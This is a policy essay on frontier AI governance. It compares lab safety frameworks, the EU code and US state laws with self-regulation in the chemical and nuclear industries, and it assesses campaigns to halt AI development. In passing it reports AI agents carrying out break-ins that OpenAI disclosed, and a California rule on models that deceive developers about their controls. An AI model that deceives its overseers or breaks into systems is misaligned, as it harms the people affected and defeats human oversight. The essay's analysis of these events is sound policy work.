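The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the closest legal equivalent of an if-then commitment. It asks developers of the most powerful models to sort risks into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier needs. They must also estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. If a developer judges a model's risks unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, where researchers had spent years working on such frameworks, was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting.

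According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies don't have to sign the code, but signing is a convenient way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Commission can demand information, inspect models and order recalls from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). No lab had written a policy that let an outsider order a recall.

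California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols before training, outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the new law as narrower and focused on transparency. The law lets each company decide what its safety framework has to achieve.

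The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of unreasonably risky models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it into line with California's law and removed the ban. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that SB 315 is largely similar to the other two laws, with one major addition, a yearly audit by an independent third party.

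| Provision | Seoul promises | EU code | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office | Published, and the company must follow it | As in California |
| Danger thresholds | Set by the company | Set and justified by the company | Set by the company | Set by the company |
| If safeguards fall short | No development or deployment | More safeguards and a new assessment | No fixed duty | No fixed duty |
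| Incident reports | No requirement | Serious incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of compliance | No requirement | AI Office can investigate | No requirement | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | None | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $1 million, then $3 million |

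METR's 2023 proposal had five parts: limits on dangerous capabilities, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The state laws add some accountability and require companies to describe their limits, protections and evaluations, but they leave out the response, which was to pause if protections fell short.

A state could still enforce a company's promise to pause if the promise was in the framework that the law requires, at least until the company rewrote it. Anthropic has made this less likely to matter by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, as Williams and Freund mention in a footnote. The rule that a company must follow its own framework may therefore not cover Anthropic's scaling policy.

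In other respects the laws go beyond the voluntary policies. Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the state laws cover incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California also requires reports when a model deceives its developer about its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But the fines are small. Even for a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

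The three state laws are closer to one success than to three. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois based its law on California's and New York's. But the copying extended the laws' reach. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework.

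### Whether the frameworks helped the laws pass

Senator Scott Wiener's supporters used the frameworks to argue for his bill, SB 53. The groups sponsoring it told legislators that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Wiener's office, says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that every company faces the same rules. It is difficult to call a rule unworkable when the companies it covers have been following something like it for two years.

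But a sponsor has reason to make a bill sound easy to comply with, so such statements don't prove that the frameworks won any votes. Senator Scott Wiener had made the same argument for SB 1047. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office, he called it a light-touch measure that put existing commitments into law, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. More companies had frameworks by 2025, which may have helped SB 53, but the more obvious difference is that SB 53 required less.

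Karnofsky has observed that politicians find it much easier to require what AI developers already do than what nobody has tried. If he is right, the frameworks made it easier for the law to require publication and testing, which labs had accepted, and harder to require a pause, which no lab had carried out under its framework. METR had expected outsiders to ask for higher standards than the companies set for themselves. Outsiders did so in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, but both governors refused.

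### What the labs lobbied for

The labs contributed to that refusal. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", and that labs had already promised to do the safety evaluations the bill required. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Musk supported it.

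Anthropic took a position in between. It first asked Wiener to remove the state's power to sue over poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm, and he accepted much of what it wanted. Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to Fortune (2024), the company valued the transparency the bill would bring but still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting rules. Amodei's letter made a veto harder to justify, though Anthropic had already helped to weaken the bill. Investors and several members of Congress were also lobbying Newsom, so nobody can say how much the labs contributed to his decision.

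*Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose models from automatically counting as high-risk under the AI Act. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for such models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Mistral, the leading French lab, had campaigned against strict rules. The proposal failed, and the final Act kept binding duties for the most powerful models. When the Act's code of practice came out in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

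The largest threat to the state laws has been federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides them. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had pressed for it, and OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in March. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. But his company's draft bill of October 2026 would have overridden some state rules.

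Congress could pass a strong law, but a federal copy of SB 53 would be weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law's enforcement depends on news reports, tips from whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. If Congress adopted the same rules and barred the states from adding to them, Illinois could lose its audits before they began. In 2023, Simeon Campos had feared a weak national rule of this kind.

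Labs have supported some binding rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill while trade groups criticised it. But trade groups make a company's real position harder to determine. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 53, though neither company appears by name in the list of opponents that legislators received.

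The labs' positions on bills match the burdens those bills would impose fairly well. OpenAI fought a bill that could have kept a model off the market and supported one that lets auditors check whether the company follows its own framework. This is close to what the absorption theory predicts, but a lab that was only pretending would have had little reason to support audits when it could have let its trade group oppose them.

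### Dividing the credit

Others besides the reformers who advised the labs can claim credit for these laws. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, supported it, so the bill had backing from people who wanted to halt frontier development as well as from people who wanted to reform it.

When two groups work on the same policy, their claims of credit can easily add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose the policy has a 40 per cent chance of passing if neither group works on it, 70 per cent if only one does, and 90 per cent if both do. Both work on it, it passes, and each claims full credit.

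- Working alone, either group would add 30 percentage points (70 − 40).
- Once the other is already at work, each adds only 20 (90 − 70).
- Together they add 50 (90 − 40).

Neither group gets credit for the original 40 points, but together they added 50. Each group adds 30 points if it joins first and 20 if it joins second. Crediting each with 30 would count 10 points twice, and crediting each with 20 would leave 10 uncredited. Economists handle this by averaging over the orders in which the groups could have joined, which gives each group 25.

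The average is a fair way to share credit afterwards but a poor guide to what to do next. A donor who knows the first group will work anyway should expect the second group to add 20 points. A lab that publishes a useful framework and then lobbies against a stricter law may add points to one bill and subtract them from another, and an account of its influence has to include both effects.

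## How voluntary reform fared in other industries

There are too few AI labs, and they differ too much, for researchers to measure how a voluntary safety scheme affects its members. Other industries have run such schemes for decades, and in one, researchers could compare hundreds of plants in the scheme with thousands outside it.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and in the industry's own polls, most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main American trade association made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care, whose six codes covered more than 100 management practices.

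Like AI labs with their safety frameworks, chemical companies set their own targets. The pollution code required them to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so.

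King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this gentle approach worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories have to file with the government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Members of the programme owned roughly a third of the plants, and the rest served as the comparison group.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A company whose score improved was therefore cleaning up faster than its peers.

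Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members, and members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but with this method they could estimate the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it.

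Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Without a comparison group, the association could have claimed much of that drop as its own achievement. King and Lenox suggest it might still deserve some credit because the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members may have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more accurately.

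Later studies with more data found different effects of the programme depending on what they measured. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that membership reduced accidents. One method gave a reduction of about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69 per cent, and another gave less than a quarter of that.

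This contrast may exist because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, AI labs may learn to prevent failures that hurt their own business well before they deal with dangers that fall mainly on other people.

### What outside certification changed

The association announced in 2002 that independent auditors would certify its members, and the audits began in 2005. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. Abolitionists and reformers might both have expected certification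 to help, because King and Lenox had blamed the early results on the lack of outside checks and penalties.

The auditors were probably checking the wrong thing. They certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, but did not require it to reach any particular level of pollution, according to an earlier draft of the emissions study (2013). The White House Accord of 2026 also lets companies write the standards that their auditors will check. By 2002, American law covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so certification also had less left to achieve. Reformers hope that laws will follow voluntary codes in AI too, though nobody has shown that the codes brought about the chemical laws.

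Andrew King was more hopeful about the reformed programme. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites his own 2005 work suggesting that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that work came out the year the audits began, so it can't show what the audits achieved.

King's research with Michael Barnett had a more worrying result. When one chemical company had an accident, the share prices of similar companies used to fall too. *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that these losses became much smaller after Responsible Care began, although King had found no improvement in members' conduct. Investors seem to have trusted the programme more than its results justified. Abolitionists have a similar fear about safety frameworks, that they reassure people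 without making the product safer.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is the best-known case of self-regulation that worked. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), calls the change in safety that followed extraordinary. His title refers to the risk that the worst-run plant in the country could ruin all the utilities.

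The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Every two years, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each site for five to six weeks. Up to two thirds of the team were on loan from the industry, so they knew how a well-run control room operated. The team graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president met privately with the 26 utilities' chief executives and told them every site's grade. Any chief executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a site that received a 5 would be shut down.

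Financial incentives reinforced this peer pressure. The utilities' mutual insurer had access to the grades and charged well-run plants lower premiums, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, also stresses that under American law the plants in effect insured one another against a major accident, so each had a direct financial stake in how the others were run.

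INPO also had a regulator behind it. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where staff had been sleeping on duty. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, which couldn't close the plant by itself, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to close. When the owner proposed a restart plan, an INPO panel condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

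King and Lenox add that regulation limited competition between utilities. The utilities were therefore hardly racing in the racing model's sense. A utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a cheaper neighbour, and it could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant without helping a rival.

INPO's success is harder to measure than Responsible Care's failure, because there was no group of similar American plants outside it. Emergency shutdowns became significantly rarer after the 1980s, but the government had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. If meltdowns would have happened once every 20 years on average without INPO, there would still have been about a 22 per cent chance (e⁻¹·⁵) of none in 30 years.

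### Cage-free eggs and the quarrel over animal welfare

Animal advocates have had the same argument as AI safety advocates for much longer. Gary Francione, an American law professor, argued in *Rain Without Thunder* (1996) that campaigns for better treatment of farm animals do not lead towards ending their use. He reasoned that as long as the law treats animals as property, owners will accept mainly the reforms that suit them, and gentler treatment will make customers more comfortable buying the product. He wants advocates to promote veganism instead. Liron Shapira similarly complains that a worried AI lab makes it acceptable for anybody to build AI.

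Reformers have persuaded food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Sarfas reports in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges due by 2024, up from 89 per cent a year earlier. The count covered 1,147 companies, according to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* (2025). That is far better than a simple version of the absorption theory would predict, since cage-free eggs generally cost more.

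The figures warrant some caution because they come from the campaigners themselves. They also count companies rather than hens, so a small café chain that keeps its promise can offset a huge supermarket that does not. Laws also contributed to the shift away from cages. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reports that the European Union has banned the old battery cages since 2012, though it still allows larger ones, and that ten American states have banned such cages or restricted the sale of eggs from them.

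The campaigners attached public deadlines to the companies' pledges and kept checking on them, rather than relying on goodwill. The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025) describes a yearly ranking in which the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection groups, praises companies that keep their word and names "Bad Eggs". Checking where a company buys its eggs is also easier than checking whether a model is safe. A supermarket that switches a year before its competitors loses some profit but keeps its place in the market.

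None of this answers Francione's objection that companies can keep every promise and still farm animals. To test his view, we would need to know whether people who buy cage-free eggs go on to support further reforms or stop worrying. MIRI similarly objects that a lab could follow its safety framework perfectly and still build superintelligence.

Moving hens out of cages usually makes them better off, even if egg farming never ends. But for someone who wants AI labs halted, safety work at a lab is as valuable only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody can observe that chance.

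### How governments banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and governments later tightened this to a full phase-out. Several conditions made this worldwide ban achievable. A handful of companies made most of the supply. The largest, DuPont, had opposed regulation for years but began supporting international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer countries more time and, from 1990, money.

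Customers could still buy refrigerators after CFCs were phased out. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute, because greater capability is the product. Companies could keep selling today's models or build narrower ones, but they would have to give up the capability gains that investors are paying for. The trade restrictions on CFCs are a more encouraging precedent for a halt, since few companies can make the most advanced chips.

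### Which conditions hold for frontier labs

| Condition | Responsible Care | Nuclear operators | Cage-free pledges | CFC treaty | Frontier labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Closure by the regulator, loss of insurance | Bad publicity, legal bans in some places | Trade restrictions, national laws | Small state fines, larger EU ones |
| Verification | Self-assessment, then audits of management systems | Expert inspections every two years | Campaigners track each pledge | Countries report production and trade | Voluntary testing, auditors the labs hire |
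| Shared cost of one failure | Falling share prices | Liability, insurance and reputation | Small | Everyone shares the ozone layer | Mostly reputation |
| Few companies | About 160 members, many outsiders | 26 utilities | More than 1,000 | A few large producers | Fewer than ten leaders, in several countries |
| Substitute | For some chemicals | Not needed | Cage-free eggs | Yes, for most uses | None that is equally capable |

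Frontier labs meet only one of these conditions fairly well, the small number of companies. Even that helps them less than it helped the utilities, because the labs compete fiercely and some are in China. An accident at one lab does affect the others, but only weakly. The Hugging Face break-in led both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training, but Google kept launching models, and no lab has to pay for a rival's accident.

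The US government can put strong pressure on the labs, as it did when it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. But that dispute was about one jailbreak, and officials were not enforcing a standard the industry had agreed on. The American testing centre has $10 million a year to examine frontier models. INPO, the nuclear power industry's own safety body, had $99 million in 2010, paid for by the utilities, and matched industry salaries so that it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

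INPO's record also complicates the usual demand for transparency, because its grades had force even though it never published them. Rival executives and the insurer saw them, and INPO told the regulator about serious problems. Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings would matter less if an official who could stop a training run had read the full version. INPO's other methods would be harder for labs to copy, since an inspector on loan from OpenAI could learn Anthropic's trade secrets. Antitrust law is another obstacle. King and Lenox note that it limits how far a trade association can punish its members, and it might also limit agreements between labs to delay a model.

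INPO was also slow. More than three years passed between its first warnings about Peach Bottom and the executives' departure. By comparison, OpenAI took about three and a half years to go from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

### How far the comparison carries

We can't infer from these cases how often self-regulation survives competition, because people study them for being unusually large, successful or notorious. The Deepwater Horizon commission also describes two less famous schemes that failed. In 2004 the American financial regulator let investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities had fended off regulation of toxic coal ash with a voluntary plan, but in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

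Voluntary reform has also succeeded outside the famous cases. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues reviews research on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits. The two most systematic studies found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others did. ISO 14001 audits check management systems, as Responsible Care's did, so this kind of certification may sometimes work even though it had no measurable effect there.

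The sample is skewed towards industries in trouble. Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes arise where the public and government think an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted. The chemical companies acted after Bhopal and the nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island, and in both cases most of the industry survived to learn from the accident. Reformers who hope for an INPO for AI may be relying on an accident bad enough to unite the labs but small enough to recover from. The Hugging Face break-in has so far produced pauses, pledges and an accord without penalties.

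## What campaigns to halt development have achieved by the same measures

Even if voluntary reform has a poor record, campaigning for a halt isn't necessarily a better plan. It would be better only if a halt were achievable, or if the campaign did more good than the same effort spent on reforming the labs. People have campaigned for a halt since March 2023, long enough to compare their demands with the results.

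### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023 asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

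No lab stopped development after the letter. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing its existing plans, and he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering the company that became xAI.

That September, Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, told the Guardian that the letter had made it socially acceptable to voice fears about AI. He may be right, since Britain announced its AI Safety Summit within three months of the letter. But ministers had also just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were alarming enough on their own.

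The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no time limit. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* prints the statement in full. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser. Stuart Russell also signed, but called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The number of signatories therefore overstates support for what MIRI wants.

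### Bills in Congress and Parliament

Less than a year later Bernie Sanders became, according to Axios, the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar introduced a companion in the House the next day. Under the House version, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train a system with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Labs also could not modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, so on a strict reading they could not retrain a model to fix a dangerous flaw.

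Both bills are in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Democrats won both chambers in November. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. A new bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

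In Britain, ControlAI started with a team of three briefing parliamentarians, more than 100 of whom came to support its campaign publicly. The statement they backed called for binding rules on the most powerful systems, which many reformers also want. ControlAI then drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities. This definition avoids comparing machines with human minds, but waiting to see whether a system met it would be unsafe, so the bill also covers "precursors", the resources that someone could use to build such a system.

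More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said it was not the right approach. Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's help, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would get little further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

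Milder proposals have made more progress. That month a Commons committee called for a regulator that could pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Such powers would be far stronger than anything reformers have won in Britain, although labs could carry on unless the regulator stepped in. On 30 November Burnham said AI was at a tipping point and proposed four international guardrails, which he hopes G20 leaders will agree to in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them as human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, none of which limits training.

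ControlAI wrote the text of Sobel's bill and can take credit for it. Its share in the rest is harder to judge, because the committee also heard from former lab employees and the summer's break-ins would have worried MPs anyway.

MIRI has less to show so far. No government has taken up the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

### Protests and Team Human

The protests have been small. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) puts PauseAI's London march in February 2026 at more than 300 people and its November march at hundreds. In San Francisco, eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins by its agents, Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported dozens of marchers, and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two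 dozen. A new group, Irreplaceable, organised a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses on 20 October, and about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). Members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. Nobody has reported that any of these actions delayed a model.

The campaigns' warnings of human extinction may be part of the problem. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group, published a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100.

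Opponents of data centres have done better. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures in the November elections, about 33 of which were restrictive and passed. But these voters mostly objected to electricity bills and noise, and a lab blocked in one county can try to build in another.

Team Human, a campaign that began on 3 October, may reach more people than all the marches. It asks for a global slowdown through international agreements, with governments tracking AI chips and a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Center for AI Safety supports the campaign and promised to deliver its signatures to legislators. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* advertises video creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne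 a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this figure counts subscriptions rather than signatures or separate people, so a viewer who follows five of the channels is counted five times.

The campaign also cites a poll in which 68 per cent of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. That figure doesn't show how many would change their vote over the issue.

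### Binding limits now in force

No country appears to have a law that caps how powerful a model anyone may train. The European Union places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but those who meet them can use more compute. American state laws are similar. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that British regulators can't even prevent the release of a model they consider dangerous.

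The American restriction on selling advanced chips to China has probably constrained frontier training more than any other rule. It took effect in October 2022 and has since been partly relaxed. Officials imposed it to stay ahead of China, so halt campaigners can't take credit for it, but it does show that a government can restrict computing power when it wants to.

### Age, money and staff

Abolitionists reply that their campaigns are new and have little money. PauseAI and ControlAI both started in 2023, while OpenAI was founded in 2015. Three and a half years after OpenAI's founding, reformers had its charter and a seat on its board, but no lab had a safety framework and no legislature was considering one. The halt campaigns' two bills and hundred parliamentarians compare well with that, though these campaigns had the advantage of starting when AI was already front-page news.

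The claim about money is partly right. The figures below measure different things, so they can't be added up, but they give an idea of scale.

| Organisation | What it works for | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence, and regulation generally | More than 35 full-time staff, $8 million advertising campaign |
| MIRI | A worldwide halt | $6 million target for its fundraiser of December 2025 |
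| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Three people in its early work with British parliamentarians |
| Open Philanthropy | Safety research, among other causes | About $40 million offered for technical research in February 2025 |
| UK AISI | Testing and research | About $80 million a year |
| Anthropic | Safety inside the lab | More than 100 technical staff moved to safety work in November 2026 |

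The first staff figure comes from the Future of Life Institute (2026). Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives the figure for UK AISI as eight times the American testing centre's budget. In November alone, Anthropic moved about three times as many people to safety work as the Future of Life Institute employs.

Politico reported in 2024 that the institute had received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. The institute also spends money on goals other than a halt. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) quotes advertisements from its $8 million campaign that discuss children and jobs and end by asking viewers to support regulation.

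### Talent, credibility and access

Abolitionists also say that reform took people and legitimacy from them. *Have we already lost?* suggests that Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. But a researcher who is good at building filters might be a poor lobbyist, and some of Anthropic's employees would never have joined a campaign for a ban.

The charge about legitimacy has better evidence. In September 2026 Lord Goldsmith asked the British government what it was discussing with other countries about international regulation of superintelligence. In his reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister cited existing regulators and UK AISI's cooperation with its counterparts abroad. He was using one of engagement's main achievements to answer a demand for new rules. Two months later, though, Burnham based his warning about a tipping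 point on advice from UK AISI.

Reformers fear that anyone who demands a halt will lose access to labs and officials. There seems to be no public case of a lab shutting out a tester for this reason, but testers may be avoiding such demands for fear of losing access. The Center for AI Safety supports Team Human even though the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI. This is only mild reassurance, because a lab can tolerate calls for a slowdown more easily than calls for a ban. Moderation doesn't guarantee access either. The White House forced out Collin Burns, the director of its own testing centre, partly over his ties to Anthropic.

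### The radical flank effect

The two camps might also help each other. A group with extreme demands or methods can make a moderate group more acceptable, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative if the public blames the whole movement for its most extreme members.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group and another faction of the same movement, which was animal rights in one experiment and climate in the other. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the description of the other faction varied in whether it had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. When the other faction used radical tactics, participants saw the moderate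 group as less radical and supported it more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

This research gives little reason to expect PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI to help the moderates through a flank effect, because they pursue a radical agenda through lawful marches, briefings and draft treaties. Stop AI's blockades come closer to radical tactics, but few people have heard of them. More extreme tactics would also risk a backlash. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found across six experiments that extreme protest reduced support for the movements that used it.

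Evidence from real protests is more limited. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group, so it could not rule out other causes. Greater sympathy for a charity also does not show that a government or company will change its plans.

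### Whether campaigners moved the lab leaders

In February, PauseAI's marchers demanded that the heads of the leading labs publicly support a pause. By mid-September, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk had all endorsed some form of slower progress. This could be a flank effect, in which radical demands make moderate ones more acceptable, since Amodei's "pacing" looks modest compared with a 20-year prison sentence.

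The dates don't support very well the claim that these campaigns moved the labs toward a pause. Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, three months before Sanders and Sobel introduced their bills. Axios attributes the growing pressure for government intervention to the labs' own disclosures, from Mythos in April to the Hugging Face break-in in July. Altman said he had discussed with the White House the need for a slower pace, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition. Amodei still thinks the 2023 letter made little sense.

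Campaigners may have influenced the leaders in ways that leave no trace, for instance by making "pause" a familiar word. But the leaders would probably have said much the same after such a summer without any marches, so their statements are very weak evidence for a flank effect. The lab leaders and employees have more clearly helped the campaigners. On its website, Team Human uses the leaders' statements and the employees' petition to argue for its own, stronger demand.

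### From "reform failed" to "a halt would succeed"

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and a worldwide halt would cut it to 5 per cent, a drop of 15 percentage points. If a donation to reform would lower the risk by 1 point, the same donation to a halt campaign would have to raise the chance of a halt by about 7 points to do as much good (1 ÷ 15). If reform would lower the risk by only 0.1 points, the campaign would have to raise that chance by only about 0.7 points. A poor record for reform therefore reduces how much a halt campaign must achieve to be the better choice, but it doesn't show that the campaign can achieve it.

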